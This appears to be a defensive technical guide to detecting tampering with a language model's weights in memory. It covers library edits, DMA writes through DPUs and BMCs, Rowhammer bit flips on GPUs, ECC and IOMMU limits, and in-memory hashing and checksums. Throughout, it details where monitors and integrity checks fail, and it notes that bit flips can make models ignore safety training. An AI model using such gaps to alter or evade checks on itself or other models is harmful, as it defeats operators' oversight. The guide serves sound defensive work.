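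Call stacks can also be incomplete. Intel's *AI Flame Graphs* (2025) notes that its method needs every layer of the software to include frame pointers, which let a tool trace the chain of function calls. Many compiled libraries leave them out. The same presentation reports that the sampling hardware on Intel's GPUs couldn't separate workloads running at the same time. If several models share a GPU, that could make it harder to tell which model ran a suspicious operation.

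Even a complete stack shows only the CPU's side of the work. eunomia-dev's *Write and Run eBPF on GPU with bpftime* points out that tools of this kind can record launches, memory transfers and their timing, but not what happens inside the GPU. Tools that add measurements to the GPU code itself provide more detail but often slow the code substantially, according to *eGPU*, a proposal for instrumentation with less overhead.

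The library in the Stealthium demonstration made its edit while the program was preparing the model to answer. Servers do much of their unusual GPU work at that stage, as they convert weights and run trial inputs, so an extra operation is harder to notice. A monitor that starts only once the server is ready misses this period, and one that builds its baseline from an already compromised start may classify the malicious launches as routine.

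### Choosing signals

Each of the following signals has innocent causes, so an alert is a reason to investigate rather than proof of tampering.

| Signal | Normal activity that triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write into another process's memory | Debugging, live software patches | Changes from inside the process, the kernel or a device |
| Debugger attachment | Diagnosing a stalled server, collecting crash reports, profiling | Writes through procfs or process_vm_writev, which don't require a debugger to attach |
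| Unexpected library | Upgrades, optional packages that load on first use | Hostile code in an approved package, code that runs from text in memory |
| New executable memory | Software that compiles code while running | Python code that the interpreter reads as data, code on the GPU |
| Call to a weight-update interface | Authorised updates | Edits that bypass the interface |
| GPU work from unfamiliar code | New software versions, adapters, profilers | Changes that involve no GPU request, hostile code that runs under a trusted function's name |

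Monitoring tools can trigger these alerts. Ingero, for instance, reads call information from the memory of the Python process it watches, and a security product might report this as suspicious access. Such reads are much more common than writes on a production server. An operator could list the approved tools and investigate any write that doesn't match a maintenance record.

Alerts for new executable memory are especially prone to false alarms on AI servers because PyTorch and related software often compile code to suit the model and hardware, sometimes only when the first request of a certain size arrives. GPU code can also change during normal operation. *gpu_ext* (2025), a research system for managing GPUs, rewrites GPU programs and loads them back without restarting the application. The alert is more useful on a server that compiles everything during startup, because new executable memory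 a week later would be unusual.

A weight-update interface lets another program replace a model's weights without restarting the server. Teams use it during reinforcement learning, when a model generates answers between rounds of training and needs new weights after each round. The log should record who made each call and which version of the weights the call supplied. A server that only answers customers may never need the interface. If so, the operator can disable it and treat any attempted call as an incident.

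These signals are more informative together. Suppose a new file appears in the Python environment on Monday, the serving process restarts on Tuesday, and an unfamiliar function then launches GPU work. Each event has an ordinary explanation, but the sequence justifies checking the weights if nobody approved an upgrade. To connect these events, the operator needs file, process and GPU records with synchronized timestamps, stored on another machine so that an intruder on the server can't erase them.

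### How well GPU-aware monitoring has performed in tests

Researchers have begun to test closer monitoring of GPU programs. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares indirect signals from a running GPU program with patterns recorded from known-good runs. The version with added on-chip hardware support detected abnormal behaviour with a performance overhead of 4.6%, but operators can't add that hardware to GPUs they already own.

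*WarpGuard* (2026) checks the order in which code runs on both the CPU and the GPU. Earlier tools confirm that a GPU program is unmodified when it loads but reveal little about what it does afterwards. In its main security test, *WarpGuard* detected a recreated attack that diverted a GPU program from its intended path. The performance tests included AI inference for small connected devices, which is a very different workload from a large language model server.

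Neither security result shows how well the system would detect a false fact written into a language model's weights. An edit can use the same unmodified GPU programs as inference, with each running as designed. Because WarpGuard monitors the CPU and GPU together, it might detect that something launched those programs at an unexpected point, but that would need a separate test. Ingero's figures don't show this either, because they measure the overhead of recording events rather than success at detecting tampering.

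An operator can run a more relevant test before buying or relying on a product. On an isolated server, an authorised test library could make a small, known change to one block of a model's weights while the server handles realistic traffic. The operator would then check whether the product raised an alert, how long it took and whether it named the library. The test should also include an approved upgrade, a debugging session and an authorised weight update, because a product that raises the same alarm for all of them will be hard to use. A period of ordinary traffic is also needed to measure false alerts. If a monitor wrongly flags one launch in a million, a server making 16,000 launches per second would produce about 1,400 false alerts a day.

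## Watching for changes made by devices and memory faults

Endpoint monitoring records the requests programs make to the kernel. A network card can write to a server's memory without a program requesting it, and a memory fault can change stored bits without any write taking place. Either can alter a running model without leaving anything unusual in the endpoint log. To detect these changes, an operator needs the hardware's settings and error records.

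### How a device writes to memory

Monitoring tools attach to the kernel code that handles system calls, but in DMA the device itself carries out the transfer. The device's driver, which runs on the processor, gives the device an address and a length. The device then sends its data to memory over the server's internal connections while the processor does other work.

A monitor can record the driver's preparations, but the device's writes involve no system call and run no kernel code. Logging each write would also be impractical, because a 400-gigabit network card can receive 50 gigabytes per second. If it writes 256 bytes at a time, a common size, it makes nearly 200 million writes per second.

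In normal operation, a device writes only to the addresses its driver supplied. A device with hostile firmware can write to other addresses. The host does not prepare for these writes, so it has no setup to record.

An operator who watched only the volume of traffic would probably not notice such a write, because it could be small compared with normal traffic. The Llama 3 8B matrix in the earlier ROME example takes up 117 megabytes at two bytes per weight. At 50 gigabytes per second, a device could overwrite the whole matrix in under three milliseconds.

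Many AI clusters also use DMA to let network cards write directly into GPU memory, so servers can exchange data without first copying it through main memory. This access could also let a compromised card reach the model weights held there.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

In an October 2026 demonstration, Eclypsium altered a model's weights through a DPU with certain protections switched off. Garland describes the compromise as outside the view of traditional security controls, as one would expect of a DMA write.

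According to CNN's story in Scripps News, an attacker can start from either the DPU or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Once the attacker has access to the DPU, they can read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

Getting that access may not be very hard on a poorly maintained server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits. The researcher HD Moore disclosed more BMC flaws in summer 2026, and CNN reports that these offer a way into the kind of system Eclypsium attacked. An intruder still has to reach the BMC, and operators can make that harder by keeping it on a separate management network.

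NVIDIA's spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and told CNN the company had found nothing in them new to the industry. Joe FitzPatrick, one of the two outside specialists who reviewed the work, agreed the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks but saw no reason to doubt the results. The other, Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, described a general attack path on modern infrastructure and argued that solutions have to start much lower in the stack.

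These views are compatible. The access method is old, and Eclypsium's contribution was to show its effect on a model's answers. Eclypsium also accepts that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. The practical importance therefore depends on how many AI servers have the protections switched on, which CNN's story does not report.

Eclypsium sells security products for firmware and AI infrastructure, so it benefits from concern about this risk. NVIDIA's involvement and the two outside reviews make the technical result more credible. Still, a few changed answers don't show how reliably an attacker could make a precise edit to a large commercial model. The researchers say other manufacturers' hardware could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

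The DPU and the BMC each run software separate from the host's operating system, so a security agent on the host normally won't record logins to either. Operators should collect these devices' logs separately and look for unfamiliar logins, firmware updates and restarts that don't match a maintenance record.

### What the IOMMU blocks and records

The main protection against unwanted DMA is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that limits which memory each device may reach. The kernel keeps a table for each device, listing the pages that the device may read or write. When the device sends a request, the IOMMU looks up the address in the table. If the table doesn't allow the access, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault.

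Suppose a driver has set aside 64 megabytes of main memory for a network card. If the card tries to write outside that area, to a page that holds the serving process's safety-filter settings, the IOMMU blocks the write and the settings stay the same. Linux then records the device and the address it tried to reach in the kernel log, so the operator can tell that something is wrong with the card, its firmware or its driver.

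Software bugs can also cause IOMMU faults. A fault that has appeared at every startup since the server was installed probably comes from a bug. A new fault from a DPU that has run without any for months deserves prompt investigation.

Whether the IOMMU offers any protection depends on its mode:

| IOMMU setting | Main memory a device can reach | What the fault log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Off | All of it | Nothing |
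| On, in passthrough mode | Usually all of it | Very little, because the IOMMU allows almost every request |
| On, with separate limits for each device | Only the areas the kernel has opened to that device | Attempts to reach other areas |

Administrators sometimes choose passthrough mode because it makes transfers faster. A server in this mode could pass an audit that checked only whether the IOMMU was on.

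Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the IOMMU is disabled by default in BIOS settings, which control how a machine starts. Defaults vary between manufacturers, so an operator should check the IOMMU mode on the running server, and again after firmware updates. An empty fault log is reassuring only if the IOMMU was enforcing limits at the time.

Even with strict limits, the IOMMU may not cover direct transfers between a network card and a GPU. Sending these transfers through the IOMMU can slow communication between servers, so some operators let the two devices communicate directly. The IOMMU then can't block or log a write from the card to GPU memory.

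The IOMMU also can't detect whether a permitted write is harmful. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with a compromised GPU in a server whose IOMMU was on. The GPU could reach only the part of main memory it used to exchange messages with its driver. But the researchers found dozens of places where the driver's code used values from those messages without checking them. By altering such values, they gained full administrator control of the host. The GPU wrote only to memory it was allowed to use, so those writes gave the IOMMU no reason to report a fault.

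### Using a DPU to watch the host

Defenders can also use a DPU's access to host memory. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus threat detection service runs on the company's BlueField DPUs. According to NVIDIA, it analyses memory to detect threats and monitor integrity while AI workloads run, without affecting their performance.

The technology integrator WWT describes Argus more narrowly, as analysing "specific snippets of the host kernel state". The kernel's state includes its records of running processes, loaded drivers and network connections. Reading these records from a separate computer can expose an intruder who has tampered with the host's own tools. Such a monitor might still find the connections that the VoidLink malware hid.

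These records are in main memory, so checking them wouldn't reveal altered weights in GPU memory. "Integrity" could refer to the kernel, program code or something else. Before relying on Argus to verify a model, an operator should ask NVIDIA what it hashes and whether it reads GPU memory. The isolated-server test suggested for endpoint products would also show whether Argus reports altered weights.

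NVIDIA promotes the DPU as isolated from the host, so that an intruder who takes over the host can't simply switch off the monitor. That is an advantage over an agent running on the host, but it depends on the DPU itself being secure. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes a way to bypass secure boot on the BlueField-3. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a machine starts only approved software. Lyakhov used the bypass to build what the talk's abstract calls the first known DPU bootkit, hostile code that runs before the operating system starts. The DPU could then launch a DMA attack on the host.

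The bypass concerns the BlueField-3's startup process rather than Argus. But an intruder who controls how the DPU starts could alter any monitor running on it and the reports that monitor sends. Isolation from the host would not help, because the intruder would already be on the DPU.

If the monitoring software works with read-only access, operators can reduce this risk by setting the IOMMU to let the DPU read the monitored pages but not write to them. A compromised DPU could still read those pages, but the IOMMU would block its attempts to change them.

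### How one flipped bit changes a weight

The memory in GPUs and servers stores each bit as a small electrical charge. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row of memory cells many times per second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses one row, which makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, so some bits can flip before the next refresh. The program accesses only its own memory, so neither the operating system nor the IOMMU blocks it.

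How much damage a flip does depends on which part of a number it hits. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The exponent sets the number's scale. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 has a fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary), because 2^(126 − 127) is 0.5. Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 changes the stored exponent to 254 (11111110), so the number becomes 2^(254 − 127), or about 1.7 × 10^38.

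Most weights in a model are between −2 and 2, and every number in that range has a 0 as its first exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 can therefore turn almost any weight into an enormous number, which overwhelms the others in the calculation.

Many models use 16-bit numbers to save memory. One such format, FP16, has only five exponent bits, so the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. That is much smaller than 1.7 × 10^38 but still large enough to ruin a model. A flip in the lowest fraction bit only changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

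### GPUHammer

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed these effects on a real GPU in *GPUHammer*. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card, a laptop RTX 3080 and an A100 data-centre GPU, spending 30 hours on each of four banks (sections of memory) per GPU. They found eight flipped bits in total on the A6000 and none on the other two.

The researchers then tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. They made 50 attempts with each flip, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the first exponent bit and cut accuracy from 57–80% to 0.12% or less, about what random guessing would achieve on a test with 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

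An operator would probably not notice the fraction flips, which cause a loss of less than 0.1 points, but the flips would still change a hash of the weights in memory.

The experiment had important limits. The attacker's program had to share a GPU with the model, and the GPU's error correction was off. The researchers found no flip that would hit the first exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, though they expected a longer search to find one. They also tested only image models. Later work suggests that language models are vulnerable to more selective changes. Lin and colleagues note in *GPUBreach* that researchers have used bit flips to make language models ignore their safety training.

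Operators can control whether a GPU is shared. If one serving process has a GPU to itself, another customer's program can't attack the model from the same GPU. The operator can also keep a list of the processes that should be using each GPU and investigate any others. Neither measure will help if the hostile code is inside the serving process, as it was in the Stealthium demonstration.

### GPUBreach

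In GPUHammer, the attacker could change only the bits that happened to be vulnerable. *GPUBreach* used a few bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. An ordinary program on an RTX A6000 could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' memory. Error correction was off in this study too.

The researchers used this access to change a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Running times changed by less than 7%, so a monitor that watched only response times might not have raised an alert.

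The weights did not change in that test, so even a complete check of the resident weights would have passed. Detecting the problem requires checking the GPU's program code as well, or testing the model's answers. Lin and colleagues point out that users normally can't inspect the code in GPU memory.

Bit flips in CPU memory can also affect a model that runs on a GPU. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit in compiled serving code, which made responses 97 to 125 times slower without changing the weights or the output.

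### What error-correcting code can fix

The usual defence against flipped bits is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can correct or report some errors. NVIDIA recommends enabling ECC to protect GPUs against Rowhammer. ECC would have corrected the single-bit flips in *GPUHammer*.

On the A6000, Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10% in machine-learning tests with ECC on, and the extra bits took up about 6.5% of the memory. Some cloud providers leave ECC off by default, so operators who rent GPUs should check the setting. With ECC off, the GPU can neither correct flipped bits nor count them.

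*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ECC would stop a stronger attack. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 per gigabyte for *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell close enough together to defeat ECC.

On the A6000, the results suggest that ECC protects data in blocks of 16 bytes. What happens to a block depends on how many of its bits flip:

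| Flipped bits in a block | What ECC does | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit | A higher count of corrected errors |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it | A logged error, followed by a GPU reset |
| Three | Can change a fourth bit and leave the data wrong | Possibly just another "corrected" error |

The third row is the most serious for someone checking a model. Three flipped bits can produce the same pattern of check bits as a single error elsewhere in the block. The hardware then "corrects" a bit that was right, reports success and lets the program continue with four wrong bits.

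The team could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three GPUs didn't allow it. They attacked four banks, spending about a day on each bank for each pattern of test data. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one case of three flipped bits that corrupted data without stopping the program.

*GPUThor* showed that the remaining errors were enough to take control of the host with ECC on, and that the three-bit error was enough even with the IOMMU also on. Someone with that much control could change the model, its code or the monitoring software directly. The paper did not measure the effect on an AI model's answers.

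### Error counts and GPU resets as alarms

Rowhammer attacks are hard to see in a log of system calls, but on a GPU with ECC they can cause a clear pattern of memory errors. In the *GPUThor* test, the A6000 averaged about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and made it unusable until someone reset it. A GPU that had worked for months and then needed several resets in a day would stand out even without specialist monitoring.

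The driver also logs where each uncorrectable error occurred. At the next reset, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row of memory with a spare. Each bank has eight spares. After a ninth error in the same bank, the GPU sets a failure flag, which makes the GPU eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. An operator who investigates the first few errors would start most of a day earlier than one who waits for the flag.

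Corrected errors can provide an earlier warning because they don't stop the GPU. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool reports their count, and a reading takes about 0.2 seconds. One version of the *GPUThor* attack took about four days to find suitable bits while avoiding uncorrectable errors, so it would have caused no resets in that time. The single-bit errors during the search should still have raised the corrected count. An operator would have had far more time to detect the search than the final stage, which took less than two minutes.

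The corrected count has to be read often because Lin and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. With ECC off, their most effective test on the A6000 produced about 1,500 flips per hour. If corrected errors accumulated at that rate, the counter could become unreliable within a few hours. A reading every few minutes would show the rise, but a daily reading might show only a total that had stopped changing.

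As with endpoint logs, the operator should send the readings to another machine, partly because some of NVIDIA's error counters reset to zero when the driver reloads. The operator can then compare each GPU with its own history and with similar GPUs nearby. Ageing or overheated memory also produces errors, so a rise in errors alone doesn't prove an attack.

Resetting the GPU and reloading the model could also leave an attacker in control of the host. After an uncorrectable error, programs on the A6000 could keep running for up to 10 milliseconds. On a server with its IOMMU off, the researchers needed less than one millisecond of that time to gain administrator control of the host, and they kept it after the GPU stopped. Several unexplained memory errors are therefore a reason to examine the host as well.

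Resets are a less useful signal on some data-centre GPUs. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so the rest of the GPU keeps working. The operator might see only one serving process crash and restart. An alert on the logged memory error would cover both kinds of GPU.

### Which GPUs researchers have shown to be vulnerable

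The successful GPU attacks in *GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* were all on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Most large language models in data centres run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different design. The table combines the results from *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor*.

| Memory type | GPUs with flipped bits | GPUs with none in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards |
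| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. In *GPUThor*, the researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each additional GPU, using methods they had developed on other cards. They suggest that the GPUs without flips may have different built-in defences that a more sophisticated attack could overcome. *GPUHammer* found only eight flips on the A6000, and a year later *GPUThor* found more than 57,000 in four banks of the same model.

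HBM is vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite earlier laboratory tests in which other researchers used specialised equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips. Attacking the same memory from a program running on a GPU is harder, and none of the three studies achieved it.

Newer data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, use HBM3 or later memory, which has its own ECC in addition to any in the GPU. The memory's ECC can correct single bit flips before the rest of the system detects them, which protects the model but may also hide early signs of an attack. *GPUThor* leaves attacks on HBM3 and GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6, to future research.

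According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's security notice indicates that Rowhammer may affect several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper (the H100's generation) and the newer Blackwell. For operators of these GPUs, Rowhammer is currently a less immediate concern than a compromised library or an exposed DPU. Leaving ECC on and collecting the error counts still makes sense because both also help with ordinary memory failures.

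## Checking the weights and other model state in memory

The most direct way to find a memory-only change is to read the weights in memory and compare them with a baseline. This can reveal a change caused by a library, another program, a network card or a memory fault, because all of them change the bytes in memory. The operator needs a baseline made for this purpose, since a hash of the model file will not match a hash of the weights in memory.

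### Why the file's hash does not match

A hash depends on exact bytes, and computers can store the same number as different bytes. For example, the number 1.0 is 3F80 in hexadecimal when stored in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that many language models use, and 3F800000 when stored in 32-bit floating point.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0 | 01111111 | 7 zeros | 3F80 |
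| 32-bit | 0 | 01111111 | 23 zeros | 3F800000 |
| FP16 | 0 | 01111 | 10 zeros | 3C00 |

Converting a weight from BF16 to a 32-bit float only adds zeros at the end. Every weight keeps its exact value, but the hash of the weights changes.

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number. The 8-bit scheme used in *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) divides each weight by a scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 0.004, the weights 0.500 and 0.501 both become 125. The operator can't recover the original weight from 125, so they have to quantize the weights in the file and compare the results with memory.

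The joining and splitting described earlier also change the bytes. Many model files store the query, key and value matrices separately. If the serving software joins them and divides the result between two GPUs, the first GPU may hold the top half of each. SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, also repacks quantized weights into the layout its GPU code needs, according to its documentation.

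Some defences deliberately change nearly every stored number. Liu and Chen's method mixes weights so that a single flipped bit does less damage, and mixes the layer's inputs in a matching way so that the results stay almost the same. For example, a pair of weights (1, 0) might become roughly (0.71, 0.71). A genuine model protected this way could share almost no bytes with its file.

### Making a baseline for memory

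The solution is to put a verified file through the same conversions in a trusted setting and hash the result:

1. On an isolated machine, verify the model file, the serving software and the settings.
2. Load the model with the same software versions, settings, and type and number of GPUs as the production server.
3. Once the server is ready, hash every tensor (a named block of weights) on every GPU.
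4. Record each hash with the tensor's name, GPU, shape, number format and size.
5. Sign the record and store it on another machine.
6. Repeat the measurement on the production server while it is in service, and compare.

Taking the baseline on an isolated machine matters because a baseline from the production server would include any changes already made to the model, such as an edit during startup like the one in the Stealthium demonstration.

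Comparing the hashes without the matrix names would not detect a swap of two matrices. Most layers of a language model have matrices of the same shape, so an intruder could exchange two of them and every hash would still appear in the list.

Before relying on the baseline, the operator should load the model several times and check that the hashes agree, so that any harmless differences are found in testing rather than during an incident. For example, hashes may differ because unused padding holds leftover data, or because the software chooses a different memory layout on another type of GPU.

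Some tools already do part of this work. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a way to send new weights to SGLang servers. The sender keeps a replica of the server's part of the model in CPU memory, loads the new weights into it and sends them in the correct shape. This method is meant to make updates fast, but a similar replica on a trusted machine could supply the expected bytes for a baseline.

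vLLM, another popular serving program, can record how it rearranges a model. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport*, vLLM (2026) explains that this "sharding plan" lists every operation its loader applies, along with where each piece came from and where it ended up. An investigator could use such a plan to trace a mismatch on one GPU back to a tensor in the file. The plan does not give the final bytes by itself, because each GPU still carries out the last steps after receiving its share.

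The baseline should cover more than the large matrices. Liu and Chen's protection leaves out word embeddings, normalisation parameters and quantization scales, and they cite attacks by other researchers on embeddings and scales. A scale is a particularly efficient target because changing it alters many weights at once. In the Llama 3 8B matrix from the ROME example, with one scale per row, doubling a single scale would double 14,336 weights without changing the stored 8-bit numbers.

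The measuring program also has to find where the weights are. When SGLang's image-generation engine moves layers out of GPU memory to save space, it leaves tiny placeholders there and keeps the real weights in CPU memory. A program that hashed only the GPU tensors would be checking the placeholders. All these checks also require a trustworthy measuring program.

### Authorised changes to a running model

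When a server receives new weights through a weight-update interface, the old baseline no longer matches, and an intruder's change could go unnoticed among the expected differences. Each update therefore needs a signed record and a new baseline.

SGLang can take new weights from a file, from a training process on the same GPUs, or over a network from other machines. Only the first method necessarily leaves a file that the operator can hash. SGLang's documentation describes loading from a file as the safest option for keeping a service available, because the stored copy is the source of truth.

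A hash taken partway through a weight update might match neither the old baseline nor the new one, because the update happens in stages. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* divides the process into four phases: setting up the connection, starting the update, sending the weights and finishing. The last phase may convert the weights from the file's format into the form the server uses. SGLang works similarly for the two update methods that don't use a file.

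SGLang rejects update requests unless the operator has set an administrator key, and an ordinary user's key does not work. Each update can carry a version label, which SGLang attaches to the model's answers. The label helps trace an answer to a version, but it is only text that the caller supplies. A separate command can change it without changing any weights, so a correct label doesn't show that the weights are correct.

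Several tools check weight updates during transfer. vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync* sends only the differences between two versions of the weights, with a checksum for each tensor. The default, xxh3-128, is fast and catches accidental damage, while the optional BLAKE3 is a cryptographic hash. The reinforcement-learning framework verl has its own *Delta Weight Sync*, which verifies a checksum before writing the new values into the live weights. These checks show that the update arrived intact, but they do not cover later changes to the weights.

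Sending only differences can also leave earlier tampering in place. verl overwrites only the positions that changed between versions, so if an intruder has altered a weight that the update doesn't touch, the checksum passes and the altered weight stays. The operator should hash the whole model after the update, not just the parts that changed.

rl-align's *weight sync bridge* offers a useful pattern for the record. Each update comes with a fixed list that gives the shape, number format, size and checksum of every tensor, and the receiving server then records whether the installation succeeded. An operator could add the previous version, the name of the person or system that approved the update, and a signature. The checksums in such a list describe the weights as sent, so the expected hashes for memory still have to come from a trusted copy that has gone through the same conversions.

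Adapters are simpler to check if the software keeps them separate, because the original weights keep their hashes and the baseline only needs extra entries for the adapter. But some software merges an adapter into the model, which changes the original matrices. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A ROME edit has the same form, with each thin matrix reduced to a single row or column. An investigator who finds a difference of this kind should look for an approved adapter before concluding that someone tampered with the model.

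SGLang's *checkpoint engine* can load dummy weights first and receive the real ones while the server does other startup work. An automatic baseline taken before the real weights arrive would contain hashes of the dummy weights.

The vLLM and SGLang guides to these features explain how to send, install and label weights, but they don't describe repeatedly hashing the weights while they are in service. An operator who wants this check may have to build it and retest it after each software upgrade.

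### Hashing the weights on the GPU

SHA-256 processes data in order, so a GPU cannot split the hashing of one long tensor among its thousands of processing units. A hash tree solves this by dividing the data into blocks that the GPU can hash at the same time. The GPU then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one value, the root, remains. Changing any block changes the root, and comparing the hashes lower in the tree with their earlier values identifies the changed block.

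Suppose one GPU holds 17.5 gigabytes of weights in 17,500 one-megabyte blocks. The tree has about 15 levels above the blocks. After an authorised change to one block, the software needs to rehash only that block and the 15 or so values above it. This shortcut doesn't help find tampering, because the software can't identify which block an intruder changed without reading all of them.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) computed hash trees on NVIDIA GPUs, which made hashing a model up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. They report that a CPU can take up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards. Their software can produce one hash for the whole model or one for each layer, and it works even when the weights are scattered around GPU memory.

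Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds the hashes of all the blocks together. When a block changes, the software subtracts the block's old hash and adds its new one. Each hash has to include the block's position, because otherwise an intruder could swap two blocks without changing the total.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to detect tampering before a model reaches GPU memory. Its speed suggests repeated checks are practical, but the threat they considered did not include changes to a running model.

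*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel, does propose repeated checks, and one of its examples runs every 30 seconds, but the evidence for its method is weaker. The paper puts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model at seconds rather than minutes, but doesn't report timings for individual models. Its PyTorch example code reads the model file, hashes those bytes on the GPU and then reads the file again to load the model. Used as printed, that code would check the file rather than the weights in memory.

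### What a full check costs

A 140-gigabyte model split evenly across eight GPUs takes up 17.5 gigabytes on each. The table gives the time for each GPU's share, assuming the memory speed of an NVIDIA H100 and the hashing speed from the earlier file example.

| Step | Speed | Time for 17.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights inside the GPU | 3.35 terabytes per second | 5 milliseconds |
| Copy them to main memory | 50 gigabytes per second | 0.35 seconds |
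| Hash them on one CPU core | 0.5 gigabytes per second | 35 seconds |

The eight GPUs can work at the same time. The check takes at least five milliseconds, since each GPU has to compute the hash as well as read its weights. The overhead is still small. A GPU often reads all its weights to generate one token, so a check requires about as much reading as generating one extra token.

Copying the weights out of the GPUs takes longer. Eight simultaneous copies at full speed would need 400 gigabytes per second, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* gives 100 gigabytes per second as typical for a CPU's memory. At that rate, copying the whole model would take at least 1.4 seconds, so a copy every ten minutes would occupy the connection for about 0.2% of the time. The CPU can hash the weights while the GPUs continue to answer requests, and it can hash one piece at a time to avoid storing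 a second copy of the model.

Full checks every few minutes therefore look practical on a large server, although the operator should measure their effect on response times. Methods that need less computation but cover less of the model are more useful on small devices, or for checks that run every time the hardware uses a weight.

### RADAR's checksums

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed an early check of this second kind. It was for image-recognition models with 8-bit weights, and it ran each time the processor fetched weights from main memory. RADAR divides the weights into groups and adds up each group. It then keeps only two bits of the total, M:

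S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, which always changes S_B. The table shows what happens to a group of four weights.

| Change | Weights | M | S_A, S_B | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, −5, 12, 7 | 34 | 0, 0 | |
| Top bit of 20 flips | −108, −5, 12, 7 | −94 | 1, 1 | Yes |
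| Lowest bit of 20 flips | 21, −5, 12, 7 | 35 | 0, 0 | No |
| Top bits of 20 and −5 flip | −108, 123, 12, 7 | 34 | 0, 0 | No |

In the last row, one weight falls by 128 and the other rises by 128, so the total stays the same. RADAR makes this harder to exploit by using a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. If the key subtracts the second weight, the total goes from 44 to −212, S_A changes from 0 to 1 and the check detects the flips. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart, so an attacker can't easily tell which ones are in the same group.

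In tests on the image model ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips chosen by an attack algorithm to do the most damage. It added less than 2% to the running time in a simulation, compared with about 10% for a standard checksum called CRC. When RADAR found a group with changed weights, it set all the group's weights to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this raised accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%, compared with just under 70% before the attack.

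RADAR's main weakness is in detecting changes to the lower bits. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who avoids the top bit has to flip many more bits, around 30 instead of 10 in one test. They also suggest adding a third check bit to cover the second-highest bit. Their argument fits an attacker who wants to ruin a model, but it is less reassuring about one who wants to change only a few answers, since small changes to the right weights might be enough. RADAR also predates ROME, so its tests did not include that kind of edit.

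### Error correction inside the weights

Newer work tries to repair damaged weights as well as detect them. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) adds an error-correcting code to a model without using extra memory. The method first finds the layers where flipped bits do the most harm. It then protects the top few bits of each weight in those layers and stores the code's check bits in the lowest bits of the weights in less sensitive layers.

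A secret key determines where the check bits go and which weights the code protects as a group. In the version for language models, each group contains the top four bits of 12 weights, and the code can correct up to 12 errors per group. If an attacker flips only sign bits, each group can have at most 12 errors, so the software can always repair the protected layers.

One test used SilentStriker, an attack that damages a language model's answers while keeping its text fluent. After 160 bit flips, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 70% to 37%. SANAI detected the change and restored the score to 70%.

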